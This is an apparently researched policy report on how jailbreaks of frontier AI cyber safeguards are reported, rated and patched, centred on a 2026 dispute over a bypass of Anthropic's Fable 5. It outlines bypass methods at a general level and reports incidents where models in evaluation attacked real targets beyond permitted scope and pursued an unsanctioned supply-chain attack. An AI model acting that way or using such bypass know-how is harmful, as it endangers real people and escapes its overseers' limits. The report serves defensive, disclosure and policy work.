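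This would be harder for an attacker than "within hours" suggests, because UK AISI could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the classifiers' decisions, which outsiders can't see. But the result shows how much a developer's own testing can miss. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on an automated search for universal bypasses. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after further repairs, but a small team of experts still found others.

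Safeguards have nevertheless improved. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The institute had still broken every system it tested.

CAISI checked the repair to Fable 5, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, testers inside the Commerce Department thought well of the old safeguards, which the same department had treated as grounds for an emergency order. This is Anthropic's account, however, and it includes no test figures.

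The June order also covered UK AISI, a foreign body that had helped test the model before launch. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, reportedly asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies, and the United States refused. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an administration official who called any such exemption "completely illogical". The order excluded one of the few outside teams with experience attacking these safeguards just as Anthropic was building new ones.

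Giving testers this much access carries its own risks, so an institute that runs models without their safeguards needs containment as good as the developer's. On 25 July 2026 UK AISI began a routine cyber evaluation with live internet access and with the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model disabled. On 3 August it told OpenAI that models had gone outside the permitted targets. Of the 19 events it identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, and the rest involved another developer's models. Its published incident report described sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October UK AISI also published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on).

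### When a tester may go over the developer's head

A bypass report normally goes to the developer first, because nobody else can repair a hosted model. In software security, a finder who gets no answer, or who discovers that several companies share a flaw, can also go to a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The coordinator sends the technical report to every affected company and helps them agree on a publication date, so the public learns of the flaw last. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent followed the same order without needing a coordinator. OpenAI learned of the flaws at once, and the public learned of them in September, about two months after the testing.

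A tester sometimes has good reason to tell a government before the developer has finished responding. If criminals are already using a bypass against hospitals or banks, officials may need to warn the targets. A developer may ignore a report, or dismiss a dangerous finding as trivial to protect its sales. When a technique works on several companies' models, a report to one company leaves the others exposed. CAISI has agreements with five major developers and could tell them all.

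None of these reasons clearly applied in June. Amazon's researchers had used flaws that were known or that they had planted, and Anthropic already had their report, although it is unknown for how long. The third reason comes closest to applying, because Anthropic found that rival models could produce much the same results. But an industry-wide concern would have been a reason to alert other developers, and the government acted against only one developer.

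An anonymous source told thezvi that the government had asked for the test, in which case Amazon would have needed no special reason to run it. Other unnamed people say instead that Amazon tests Fable 5 regularly because the model runs on its systems, and that Jassy called the Treasury secretary only after Amodei didn't answer the phone. thezvi, a fierce critic of the order, finds the part about the phone call hard to believe because Anthropic has plenty of other people who could have taken it.

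On either account, a technical finding reached the government through a conversation between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary, neither of them a security researcher. A spoken summary can be accurate and still omit the prompts, the model's refusals, the number of manual steps and any comparison with weaker models, all of which a written bypass report contains. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers had given the same code to Claude Opus as well as to Fable 5 and Mythos, so they could compare the models. It is not known whether Bessent heard about this. Anthropic says the government in turn gave it only verbal evidence, which made it hard to check that officials and engineers were talking about the same thing.

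Technical staff could also have tested how much the bypass let a user do. thezvi proposes taking real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not find. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would then look for it using Fable 5 and the reported technique, while others tried with the weaker models. Officials would have learned far more from the result than from arguing over whether the behaviour counted as a bypass. CAISI had already tested Fable 5 and would have been an obvious place to run the experiment.

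Executives can get attention quickly. A cabinet secretary is unlikely to read a bug report, and if attackers were about to shut down a payment system, a phone call might be the fastest way to warn the banks. Jassy could have both called Bessent and had his researchers send the full report to CAISI on the same day, but no public account of those days mentions them sending it.

### Amazon's competing interests

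Amazon has too many interests in Anthropic to be a neutral reporter. It has invested in the company and sells Claude, which gives it reason to keep quiet about a flaw. Its own Nova models compete with Claude, which gives it reason to exaggerate one. It also has cloud customers to protect and may want to stay on good terms with the administration, a motive that thezvi suspects played a part. These interests conflict, so they don't show that Amazon's report was biased either way, but they make it hard for anyone else to judge how much weight the report deserved.

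A neutral coordinator avoids this problem because it neither owns nor sells the products involved, but it probably would not have found the bypass. Amazon has its own security researchers, runs the model on its own infrastructure and loses money if customers stop trusting it, so it has the skill and a strong motive to find flaws early. The finding was also sound within its scope, since Anthropic reproduced the results and reviewed the evidence with Amazon.

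Amazon's conflicts therefore do less damage when it looks for flaws than when it tells officials how much a flaw matters. Someone without a stake could make that judgement instead. The closest candidate in the United States is CAISI, which already has the technical staff and agreements, but it isn't as neutral as a university centre. It belongs to the department that took Fable 5 off the market, and a developer may hesitate to share an embarrassing finding with colleagues of the people who can shut down its product.

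Similar conflicts of interest affect the rules now being written. Anthropic is working with Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to draft a scale for rating the severity of bypasses. Those three companies all sell Claude through their clouds and build models that compete with it. They know the subject as well as anyone, but they will help set the standard governments use to judge bypasses of their own products.

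### What Anthropic promised on 30 June

When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic published four commitments. The first is to give "designated government partners" expanded early access to certain models and their safeguards for testing before release. It applies to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's testers.

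The second commitment covers reports like Amazon's. When someone identifies a significant bypass or pattern of misuse, Anthropic will quickly investigate it, judge its priority and notify the appropriate officials. It will share the new safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them independently. It will also show officials its threat reports before publication and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse planned under the June executive order. In the other two commitments, Anthropic promises to provide staff and computing power for joint research with the government and to work towards a voluntary, industry-wide security standard.

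The commitments would give officials written, technical information about future bypasses, which they seem to have lacked in June. But Anthropic decides which bypasses are significant. It has said that every bypass of Fable 5 reported up to 30 June was minor, including Amazon's, so the promise, read literally, would not have required it to tell the government about the report that led to the shutdown. The commitments also don't specify a deadline for "quickly" or a penalty for breaking them.

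They are also promises to the US government, and they say nothing of UK AISI, which later missed the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1.

For everyone else, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform many companies use for vulnerability reports, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity bypasses of Fable 5. It also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Some findings fall outside the programme's scope. For instance, Anthropic does not treat it as a cybersecurity risk when someone gets the model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins, because the company publishes those itself. Anthropic also decides how serious each reported bypass is.

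OpenAI has made some similar arrangements. Before launching GPT-5.6, it showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it first gave the models only to a small group of trusted partners, and it told officials which partners were taking part. OpenAI has a rapid response team for bypasses and says it reproduces, mitigates and retests the ones people report. Google has agreed to testing by both institutes and is helping to draft the severity scale.

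## How the severity of a bypass is judged

Every capable model probably has bypasses, so finding one doesn't settle whether the developer should patch, restrict or withdraw the model. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof shows that a working prompt exists, but not how hard it is to find or how much an attacker gains from it. A developer needs to know both before choosing a response.

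By the end of June, Anthropic and the administration both accepted that Amazon's researchers had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards, but they still disagreed about how much it mattered and had no common scale for discussing it. For nearly two decades, software security has had the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Vendors, security teams and regulators all use these scores. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it cited CVSS and wrote that AI had no equivalent. Developers had no agreed way to decide which findings were most urgent, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

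Organizations have defined even basic terms differently. The research nonprofit FAR.AI counts a technique as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), whereas Anthropic's early, invitation-only bug-bounty test of its classifiers required answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic had also used severity to decide what counted as a bypass. Townsend reported that when the jailbreaker Pliny claimed to have beaten Fable 5, a spokesperson replied that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. That definition excludes harmless bypasses, so people end up arguing about what the word means. A severity scale avoids this argument because a finding can count as a bypass and still get the lowest rating.

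### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft scale in the first days of July, after working on it with its Glasswing partners. It covers only cybersecurity. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the technique on four axes:

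| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or attack types it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or kinds of attack |
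| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of it | Months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it confidential | Already public |

The assessor first scores capability gain by comparing the bypassed model with what an attacker already has, such as vulnerability scanners, public exploit collections and other models. The highest score on this axis is 4, for output that matches the work of experts or greatly speeds them up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker still needs expertise if only an expert can tell which answers work. If the score is zero, the assessor rates the finding CJS-0 without scoring the other axes.

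If there is some capability gain, the assessor scores the other three axes. Ease of weaponization can be confused with capability gain, but it concerns skill at getting a language model to cooperate rather than skill at hacking. A bypass could require a very skilled prompter and produce work that impresses professional hackers, or it could be a prompt that anyone can paste in but that teaches only beginners something new.

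The assessor then adds up the scores to get a provisional level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a score of zero is informational and the highest totals are critical, but does not give the cut-offs in between. In the draft's own examples, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, the highest level. An example of SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input, rates CJS-0, the lowest, because it comes from common tutorials.

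After adding up the scores, the assessor may raise the severity level but never lower it. Anthropic lists possible reasons for raising it. The bypass may have produced one especially dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may also exploit an ability that the developer cannot block soon, or combine with other unrepaired bypasses into something worse.

The one-way rule stops a developer from lowering an embarrassing severity level after calculating it. But the axis scores are also matters of judgement, so a developer that wants a low rating can give a low score for capability gain at the start, and a zero there ends the scoring. The two rules also leave it unclear whether an assessor can use discretion to raise a finding that stopped at zero.

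### Log4Shell at two dates

The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In three of the draft's entries, someone bypasses a model's safeguards and the model finds this flaw. Two of them are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool could have found it. The attacker gains a great deal, so the bypass gets a higher rating. The third is set in the present, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing and the bypass rates CJS-0.

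The 2021 case also shows why assessors need some discretion in applying the scale. A technique that finds a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth, so the total could be fairly low even for a flaw that exposed a huge number of computers. An assessor could raise the level because the output alone was dangerous enough to require a response.

A CJS level therefore means little without a date and a list of the tools that the assessor used for comparison, because it may be out of date or rest on a comparison that nobody else would accept. Another team can check a claim such as "CJS-0 in July 2026, compared with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8".

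### The Amazon finding scored twice

Too little is public about Amazon's report to give exact scores, but there is enough for a rough rating. The ratings in the second column below are based on Anthropic's claim that weaker models could match everything Fable 5 did. Those in the third are based on officials' fear that the technique exposed the abilities of Mythos.

| Axis | If weaker models match it | If it exposed Mythos-level ability |
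|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, so scoring stops | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | Fairly low: several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Disputed: Moussouris describes several manual steps, Anthropic a working demonstration |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Zero while the report was confidential, high once the press described the technique |
| Level | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, by an amount that depends on the other axes and on discretion |

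The prompts are the same in both columns, so breadth, ease and discoverability would score the same if anyone scored them in the first. Only the capability gain differs, and it decides whether the finding needs an urgent response or only needs to be recorded. In the third column, the severity level might still be well below CJS-4, because the technique was narrow and few people knew it. An assessor could then raise the level because there was no quick fix, since Anthropic's new classifier took more than two weeks.

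The third column requires more evidence than officials gave in June. The official who spoke to Axios was describing Mythos as a whole, but the scale rates what a particular technique gets out of a model. Even a very capable model can have a bypass that doesn't unlock its special abilities. To justify a 4, the officials would have had to show that Amazon's technique got expert-level work out of Fable 5.

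Anthropic's zero is better supported, because the company tested named models, but those tests covered only the material in the report.

A shared scale might not have prevented the shutdown, since the two sides could have disagreed about the first score as they did about the bypass. But it would have given Anthropic's and the government's engineers a specific question to test, namely whether the technique let Fable 5 find or exploit anything that GPT-5.5 could not.

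### A baseline that moves

Cyber defenders need these abilities too, which is the case for measuring severity against existing tools. If every scanner can find a flaw, blocking a model from finding it does little to stop attackers and makes the model less useful to the people repairing the software. The baseline also has to change as tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, made this point months before the dispute. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) noted that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

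But with a moving baseline, a bypass's severity rating can fall even though nobody has fixed the bypass. Suppose that five companies' models can all write the same dangerous exploit once someone gets past their safeguards. Each company can truthfully say that its bypass adds nothing to what attackers could get from the other four. All five bypasses then rate CJS-0, no company has an urgent reason to act, and the exploit stays available from all five models. Each rating correctly measures what one bypass adds, but together the ratings badly understate the danger.

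A developer's severity rating may also depend on how lax its competitors' safeguards are. FAR.AI tested four leading models in July with more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. It subjected each model to 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts helped design. The tests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

It found 448 universal bypasses of Grok 4.5, at a cost of about $58 to find one, and 249 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. Finding no bypasses does not show that either model is secure, because the attacks were deliberately basic and UK AISI had broken the GPT-5.6 cyber safeguards in every round of its own testing. But the difference in cost is large enough to affect judgments of severity. If a bypassed Grok counts as an existing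 tool, xAI's weak safeguards make a bypass of Fable 5 look less serious.

Another model's weak safeguards lower the severity rating of a bypass only if that model is capable enough to provide similar help. In June, by Anthropic's account, no rival matched Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a bypass that unlocked those abilities would have scored high however weak Grok's safeguards were. As other models catch up, more bypasses can get low ratings even though their output is dangerous. A sensible remedy would be for assessors to record how dangerous the output is as well as how much it adds to what other tools provide. Governments could then see when several low ratings added up to a serious problem for the whole industry.

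### Confidential techniques and harmless demonstrations

A technique that a trusted tester keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability. This is a reasonable measure of the immediate danger, because attackers cannot use a method they don't know. Scoring it this way also gives developers a reason to encourage private reporting.

However, the draft gives a discoverability score of zero both to a technique that took months of specialist work and to a simple one that its finder has not made public. Someone else is far more likely to find the simple one. Amazon's technique was simple. Its researchers had written up their finding by 11 June, and on 16 June Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted Moussouris's description of the central request. The score would therefore have gone from zero to near the top within a week. Fable 5 was already offline, so the leak did little harm, but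 a developer that had kept its model running because of a low score would then have had a publicly known bypass in a live model.

Hard techniques may not stay rare for long. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an automated method that UK AISI developed in February 2026. The method refines an attack step by step using only the model's visible responses, so it works on hosted models whose internals the attacker cannot see. In April, UK AISI found a universal bypass of GPT-5.5 within six hours. Its staff are unusually skilled, but developers should be wary of assuming that nobody else will find what one tester has found. An assessor could allow for this by rating the technique twice, once as it stands and once as if it had leaked.

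A more basic difficulty is that the more careful a tester is to keep a demonstration harmless, the less it reveals about the danger. A responsible tester demonstrating a bypass of a cyber safeguard will use known flaws or plant some, as Amazon's researchers did. This avoids creating a new weapon and lets the tester check the model's answers. But existing tools can already find most known flaws, and flaws planted for a demonstration are likely to be simple. Such a demonstration will therefore tend to score near zero for capability gain, even if the technique could do much more.

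Testers can also improve a technique after the first report. According to CNAS, UK AISI built a bypass of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, then extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. An assessor who rated only the first version would have missed the more dangerous one. The draft tells assessors to rate the technique as well as the reported outputs, but that helps only if someone tries the technique on harder tasks.

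### What CVSS left out

Software security teams have already run into problems from relying too heavily on severity scores. CVSS severity scores leave out whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected machine and what they could damage there. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by a security practitioner, cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing them at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days.

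The newsletter similarly criticizes Anthropic's axes for leaving out where the model is running. The same technique might make a customer-service chatbot write something embarrassing, but make an agent that controls a company's servers delete them. The developer usually cannot see how each customer has connected the model, so customers would have to do part of the assessment themselves. According to the newsletter, most probably won't, since most never did their part for CVSS.

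The axes also leave out whether attackers are already using the bypass. Discoverability measures only whether they could get the technique. Yet Anthropic's example of the most severe class of bypass, given on 30 June, was one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. An assessor can raise the level for active exploitation under the discretionary rule, but it seems too important to leave to discretion. A developer can also often check for it in its own logs, at least for customers whose data it keeps. In June, for example, searching the logs for earlier uses of Amazon's technique would have helped to show whether the danger was theoretical.

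### Measuring the gain by experiment

Zvi Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that would answer the objection about harmless demonstrations. One group would attack real software using Fable 5 with the reported technique, while others would use weaker models. If the Fable 5 group does no better than the others, the technique probably gives attackers nothing new on that kind of task. If it finds flaws that the others miss, the capability gain is real, and the size of the difference helps to set the score. Adding a group that uses Mythos 5, whose cyber safeguards are off, would show how much a complete bypass could deliver. Assessors could then say whether the reported technique unlocked most of Mythos's ability or only a small part of it.

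The team would need to test several flaws of different kinds, with several testers of similar skill in each group, because one success might be luck and one failure might be the result of clumsy prompting. It would also need tight security, because the flaws would be unpatched. The result would apply only to the tasks in the experiment, so a technique that did not help testers find flaws might still help someone write malware.

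The testing would probably take days. That delay matters if attackers are already using the bypass, but it matters less if the technique is confidential and the only known demonstration used known or planted flaws. A small version of the test could have begun while officials were still on the phone to Amodei, although it might not have finished before the letter arrived.

FAR.AI's figures suggest a way to measure the other end of the scale too. An assessor could estimate how much it costs to find a technique with a standard set of tools, rather than guess whether finding it takes "specialist knowledge". The estimate would depend on the tools and need regular updating, but two teams could compare their results in dollars.

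### Who should check a severity claim

Anthropic drafted a severity scale that would rate the finding that got its model shut down as zero, based on Anthropic's own tests. This is a good reason to examine the scale carefully, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the proposal as an attempt to set rules for the whole industry. Techzine agrees that the bypass was minor at most, but admits that its knowledge is very limited.

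CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its axes, and also gave a low rating to bypasses that unlock capabilities already available elsewhere. Anthropic therefore does not seem to have invented this central idea to defend itself. The conflict of interest matters more in applying the scale, because the developer chooses which models to compare and which tasks to try. In June, the developer was also the only party that had published a comparison.

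Resilient Cyber's newsletter proposes moving the scale to an independent body and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System for AI security flaws in general, including poisoned training data. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. The other founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, but also from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

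A neutral owner would still need someone to rate each report. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models across the industry and rate its severity. The government's response would depend on the rating and could range from a patch to cutting off public access. This would address several of the weaknesses above, because the assessors would try variants and not depend on the developer's choice of comparison models.

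But neither agency would have been a neutral judge in June. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and the NSA had reportedly been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Even an honest government rating that week might not have convinced anyone at Anthropic.

Two ratings would be better. The developer and an outside institute would each score the same written report and name the models they used for comparison, and both would publish their severity levels without describing the technique. If they disagreed about capability gain, they could run the experiment. CAISI is the natural outside assessor for most American reports. Where its own department is a party to the dispute, UK AISI or a nonprofit could do the second rating if the government allowed them access to the model. The export order ruled out UK AISI in June.

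### The Frontier Model Forum's version and its rivals

By December 2026, the closest thing to an industry standard was the Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, version 1.0. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores that closely match Anthropic's axes: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Each runs from 0 to 3. The first two scores form a severity rating and the other two form a likelihood rating. These two ratings are combined into a final rating from low to critical.

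Capability gain has more influence on the severity rating in the Forum's version than in Anthropic's draft. In Anthropic's draft, gain determines the rating by itself only when it is zero. Above zero, the assessor adds it to the other scores, so a public and easy technique that gives attackers only slightly more than they already had could rise several levels. In the Forum's version, gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should prevent this. The floor may also help with confidential reports, because a technique that gives attackers a large gain should no longer rate low just because few people know it.

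The Forum gives the top score for gain to a bypass that makes a model perform about as well as it would without safeguards. For Fable 5, that would mean performing like Mythos 5, which is almost exactly what officials feared in June. A score of zero means that the technique offers nothing beyond existing models and tools, including those on the black market. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a bypassed model that helps someone flood a website with traffic, a service that criminals can already buy. The Forum stresses that developers still need to handle such a bypass through their ordinary policies and standard security ratings. That partly answers the worry that several companies could each rate a shared problem at zero and ignore it.

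The framework was still a draft. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members, which makes the framework more likely to be widely used than a scale from one company. But membership does not require them to publish their ratings or let anyone else check them.

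Severity scales measure different things. CNAS's proposal has a depth axis, which records whether a bypass works for one exchange, a longer conversation or extended work as an agent. Anthropic's axes do not measure this directly, even though a serious cyberattack usually takes many steps. The bug-bounty programme 0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases the score on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how easily it transfers to other subjects and how dangerous the output is. The score does not use existing tools as a baseline.

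The same fact can raise a bypass's severity on one scale and lower it on another. A technique that works on every major company's model scores higher with 0DIN because it affects more products. It may score lower on Anthropic's scale because an attacker who cannot use one model can get the same help from another. A company deciding which repair to make first may prefer Anthropic's approach, while a government worried about the whole market has reason to consider 0DIN's as well.

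## What a patch changes and what it costs

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new classifier. A classifier is cheaper to retrain than the main model, and engineers can replace it without changing the model's other behaviour. But a classifier's decision depends mostly on the current conversation, and in cybersecurity a defender and an attacker may type the same thing. So nearly every repair also blocks some people who mean no harm, and the developer has to decide how many of these mistaken blocks to accept.

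### From the report to the repaired safeguard

Engineers first try to reproduce the bypass by running the tester's prompts many times. A model's answers vary, so a technique that worked once might work in half of all attempts or in one of a hundred. Engineers also need to find out what failed, because different faults need different repairs. The classifier may have scored a forbidden exchange too low, or its rules may never have covered the behaviour.

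Next, the developer decides which behaviour to block. Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to set out what a classifier should block and what it should allow. The choice was difficult in the Amazon case because a rule against repairing insecure code would make Fable 5 useless to many programmers, while a rule that covered only the researchers' wording would fail as soon as someone rephrased the request.

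Engineers then turn the rules into training examples. Anthropic trained its first classifiers on machine-written examples of harmful and harmless conversations, automatically generated attacks, and a separate pool of harmless material. The harmless examples matter as much as the attacks, because a classifier trained on too few ordinary debugging sessions might learn to block any mention of a vulnerability.

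The trained classifier scores each exchange on how dangerous it looks, and engineers choose the threshold above which it blocks the exchange. In research from January 2026, Anthropic often chose the threshold by first fixing how often users would be refused. It set classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and then measured how many attacks got through. One such measurement used about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data, because a classifier could otherwise score well by memorising old attacks.

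Tests on stored conversations can't fully predict how a filter will treat live users, so Anthropic also ran its final design in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A first check that uses little compute marked about 5.5% of the traffic as suspicious and passed it to a second check that uses more. The whole system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, so the second check cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

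Before release, outside testers should try the original technique and then variations on it. If they try only the original, the developer learns little beyond whether the patch blocks that one way of asking.

### Quick measures and lasting ones

Training and testing a new classifier can take weeks. If attackers are already using a bypass, the developer needs something faster. It can close the accounts involved, but other people who know the technique can still use it, and the same people may return under new names. It can lower the blocking threshold without retraining. It can also send all questions on a subject to the fallback model, as Anthropic did with almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

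Most of the burden of these measures falls on harmless users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that during launch week, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer, so a developer can sometimes correct an obvious false alarm quickly.

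A lasting repair makes the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's older classifiers judged requests and outputs separately. The redesign used a single classifier that read each output together with the request that led to it. Human attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons, and Anthropic counted a technique as high-risk if it worked on more than five. The attackers found 13 high-risk techniques in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. The new design also refused 0.038% of real traffic, down from 0.073%.

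The new version needed 50% more computing than the old one, though later versions more than made up for the increase. It reduced both missed attacks and false alarms. Lowering a threshold can't do both, because it catches more attacks only by blocking more harmless content as well.

### The safety margin in numbers

The developer sets the safety margin by choosing that threshold. Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The invented figures below show the trade-off for 10,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful.

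| Setting | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 80 | 20 | 99 | 9,801 |
| Middle threshold | 95 | 5 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Low threshold | 99 | 1 | 1,980 | 7,920 |
| Middle threshold, better classifier | 98 | 2 | 297 | 9,603 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle blocks 15 more harmful requests and 396 more harmless ones, or about 26 harmless requests for each harmful one. Lowering it from middle to low blocks only four more harmful requests, along with about 371 harmless ones for each. The ratio rises because the harmful requests still getting through are the ones that look most like ordinary work. At the low threshold, fewer than 5% of the blocked requests are harmful, and one harmful request still gets through. The last row shows a result that retraining can achieve but changing the threshold can't.

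Whether blocking 371 requests is justified depends on what the missed request could do and what the blocked users get instead. On Fable 5, they get an answer from a weaker model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argued that critics were making the wrong comparison, because Anthropic had no filter ready that would trigger only 1% of the time. The practical alternative to being sent back to Opus for 5% of queries was therefore using Opus for all of them. This is a good defence of the margin at launch but a weaker defence of widening it later, because by then users already had a version that blocked less.

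OpenAI made a similar tradeoff in July. Its safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models, and OpenAI accepts that this inconveniences harmless users. Those users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### The June patch to Fable 5

Anthropic says the technique described in Amazon's report unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers had blocked as a safety margin. The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

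CyberScoop reported the figure as 99.9%, but Anthropic claimed only "over 99%" in its announcement. The difference matters if attackers can automate their attempts, because a filter that fails once in 100 attempts lets through ten times as many as one that fails once in 1,000. Both figures apply only to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gave no rate in the announcement for reworded versions or related techniques, which an attacker would try next.

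Anthropic gives no number for the side effects either. It says that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that the company will keep working to reduce this. Anthropic also says that at launch, all the safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Without a figure for July, readers can't tell whether the patch raised that rate by a tenth of a percentage point or by several points. An average would also hide differences between users, since someone who repairs insecure code all day will trigger a cyber filter far more often than someone who writes marketing copy.

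Anthropic reports that CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This does not show how much the new classifier improved on the old one or whether CAISI tried variants of Amazon's technique. CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement.

Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the government's letter of 30 June cited, as reasons for lifting the controls, Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks and to work with the government on releases. The Commerce Department had also updated its assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. The patch may have contributed to that assessment, but the reported contents of the letter include no blocking rate that Anthropic had to meet.

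### Loosening the biology classifier

Five weeks after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic loosened a different safeguard. On 7 August, it announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a new classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help users understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results or learn biology, and could give clinicians more help with their work.

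The launch classifier had blocked almost all biology because Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities unavailable elsewhere. The company said waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that the classifier still generally triggered on dangerous content and dual-use research.

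Anthropic retrained the classifier instead of simply raising the threshold, which would probably have let more dangerous requests through along with the harmless ones. The retrained classifier is meant to work like the last row of the table, with fewer false alarms and little or no loss of protection. The published 85% reduction supports the claim about false alarms, but Anthropic did not publish the rate of missed attacks before and after the change, and the word "generally" allows for some loss of protection.

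Fable 5 still does not answer questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers gained little. By August those questions went to Opus 5, which is newer than the model that answered them at launch, Opus 4.8. With a better fallback model, users lose less when a harmless question is flagged by mistake, and the safeguard can keep flagging the same questions, provided the fallback lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic says Opus 5 does not match Fable 5 in biology.

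The biology update shows that a developer can later narrow a margin that was too wide, but doing so took nearly two months and expert advice. It is also easier in biology, where a question about someone's blood test rarely resembles work on a weapon. The request at the centre of the Amazon report was to repair some code, which is harder to distinguish from harmful work.

### Whether the Amazon finding could be repaired at all

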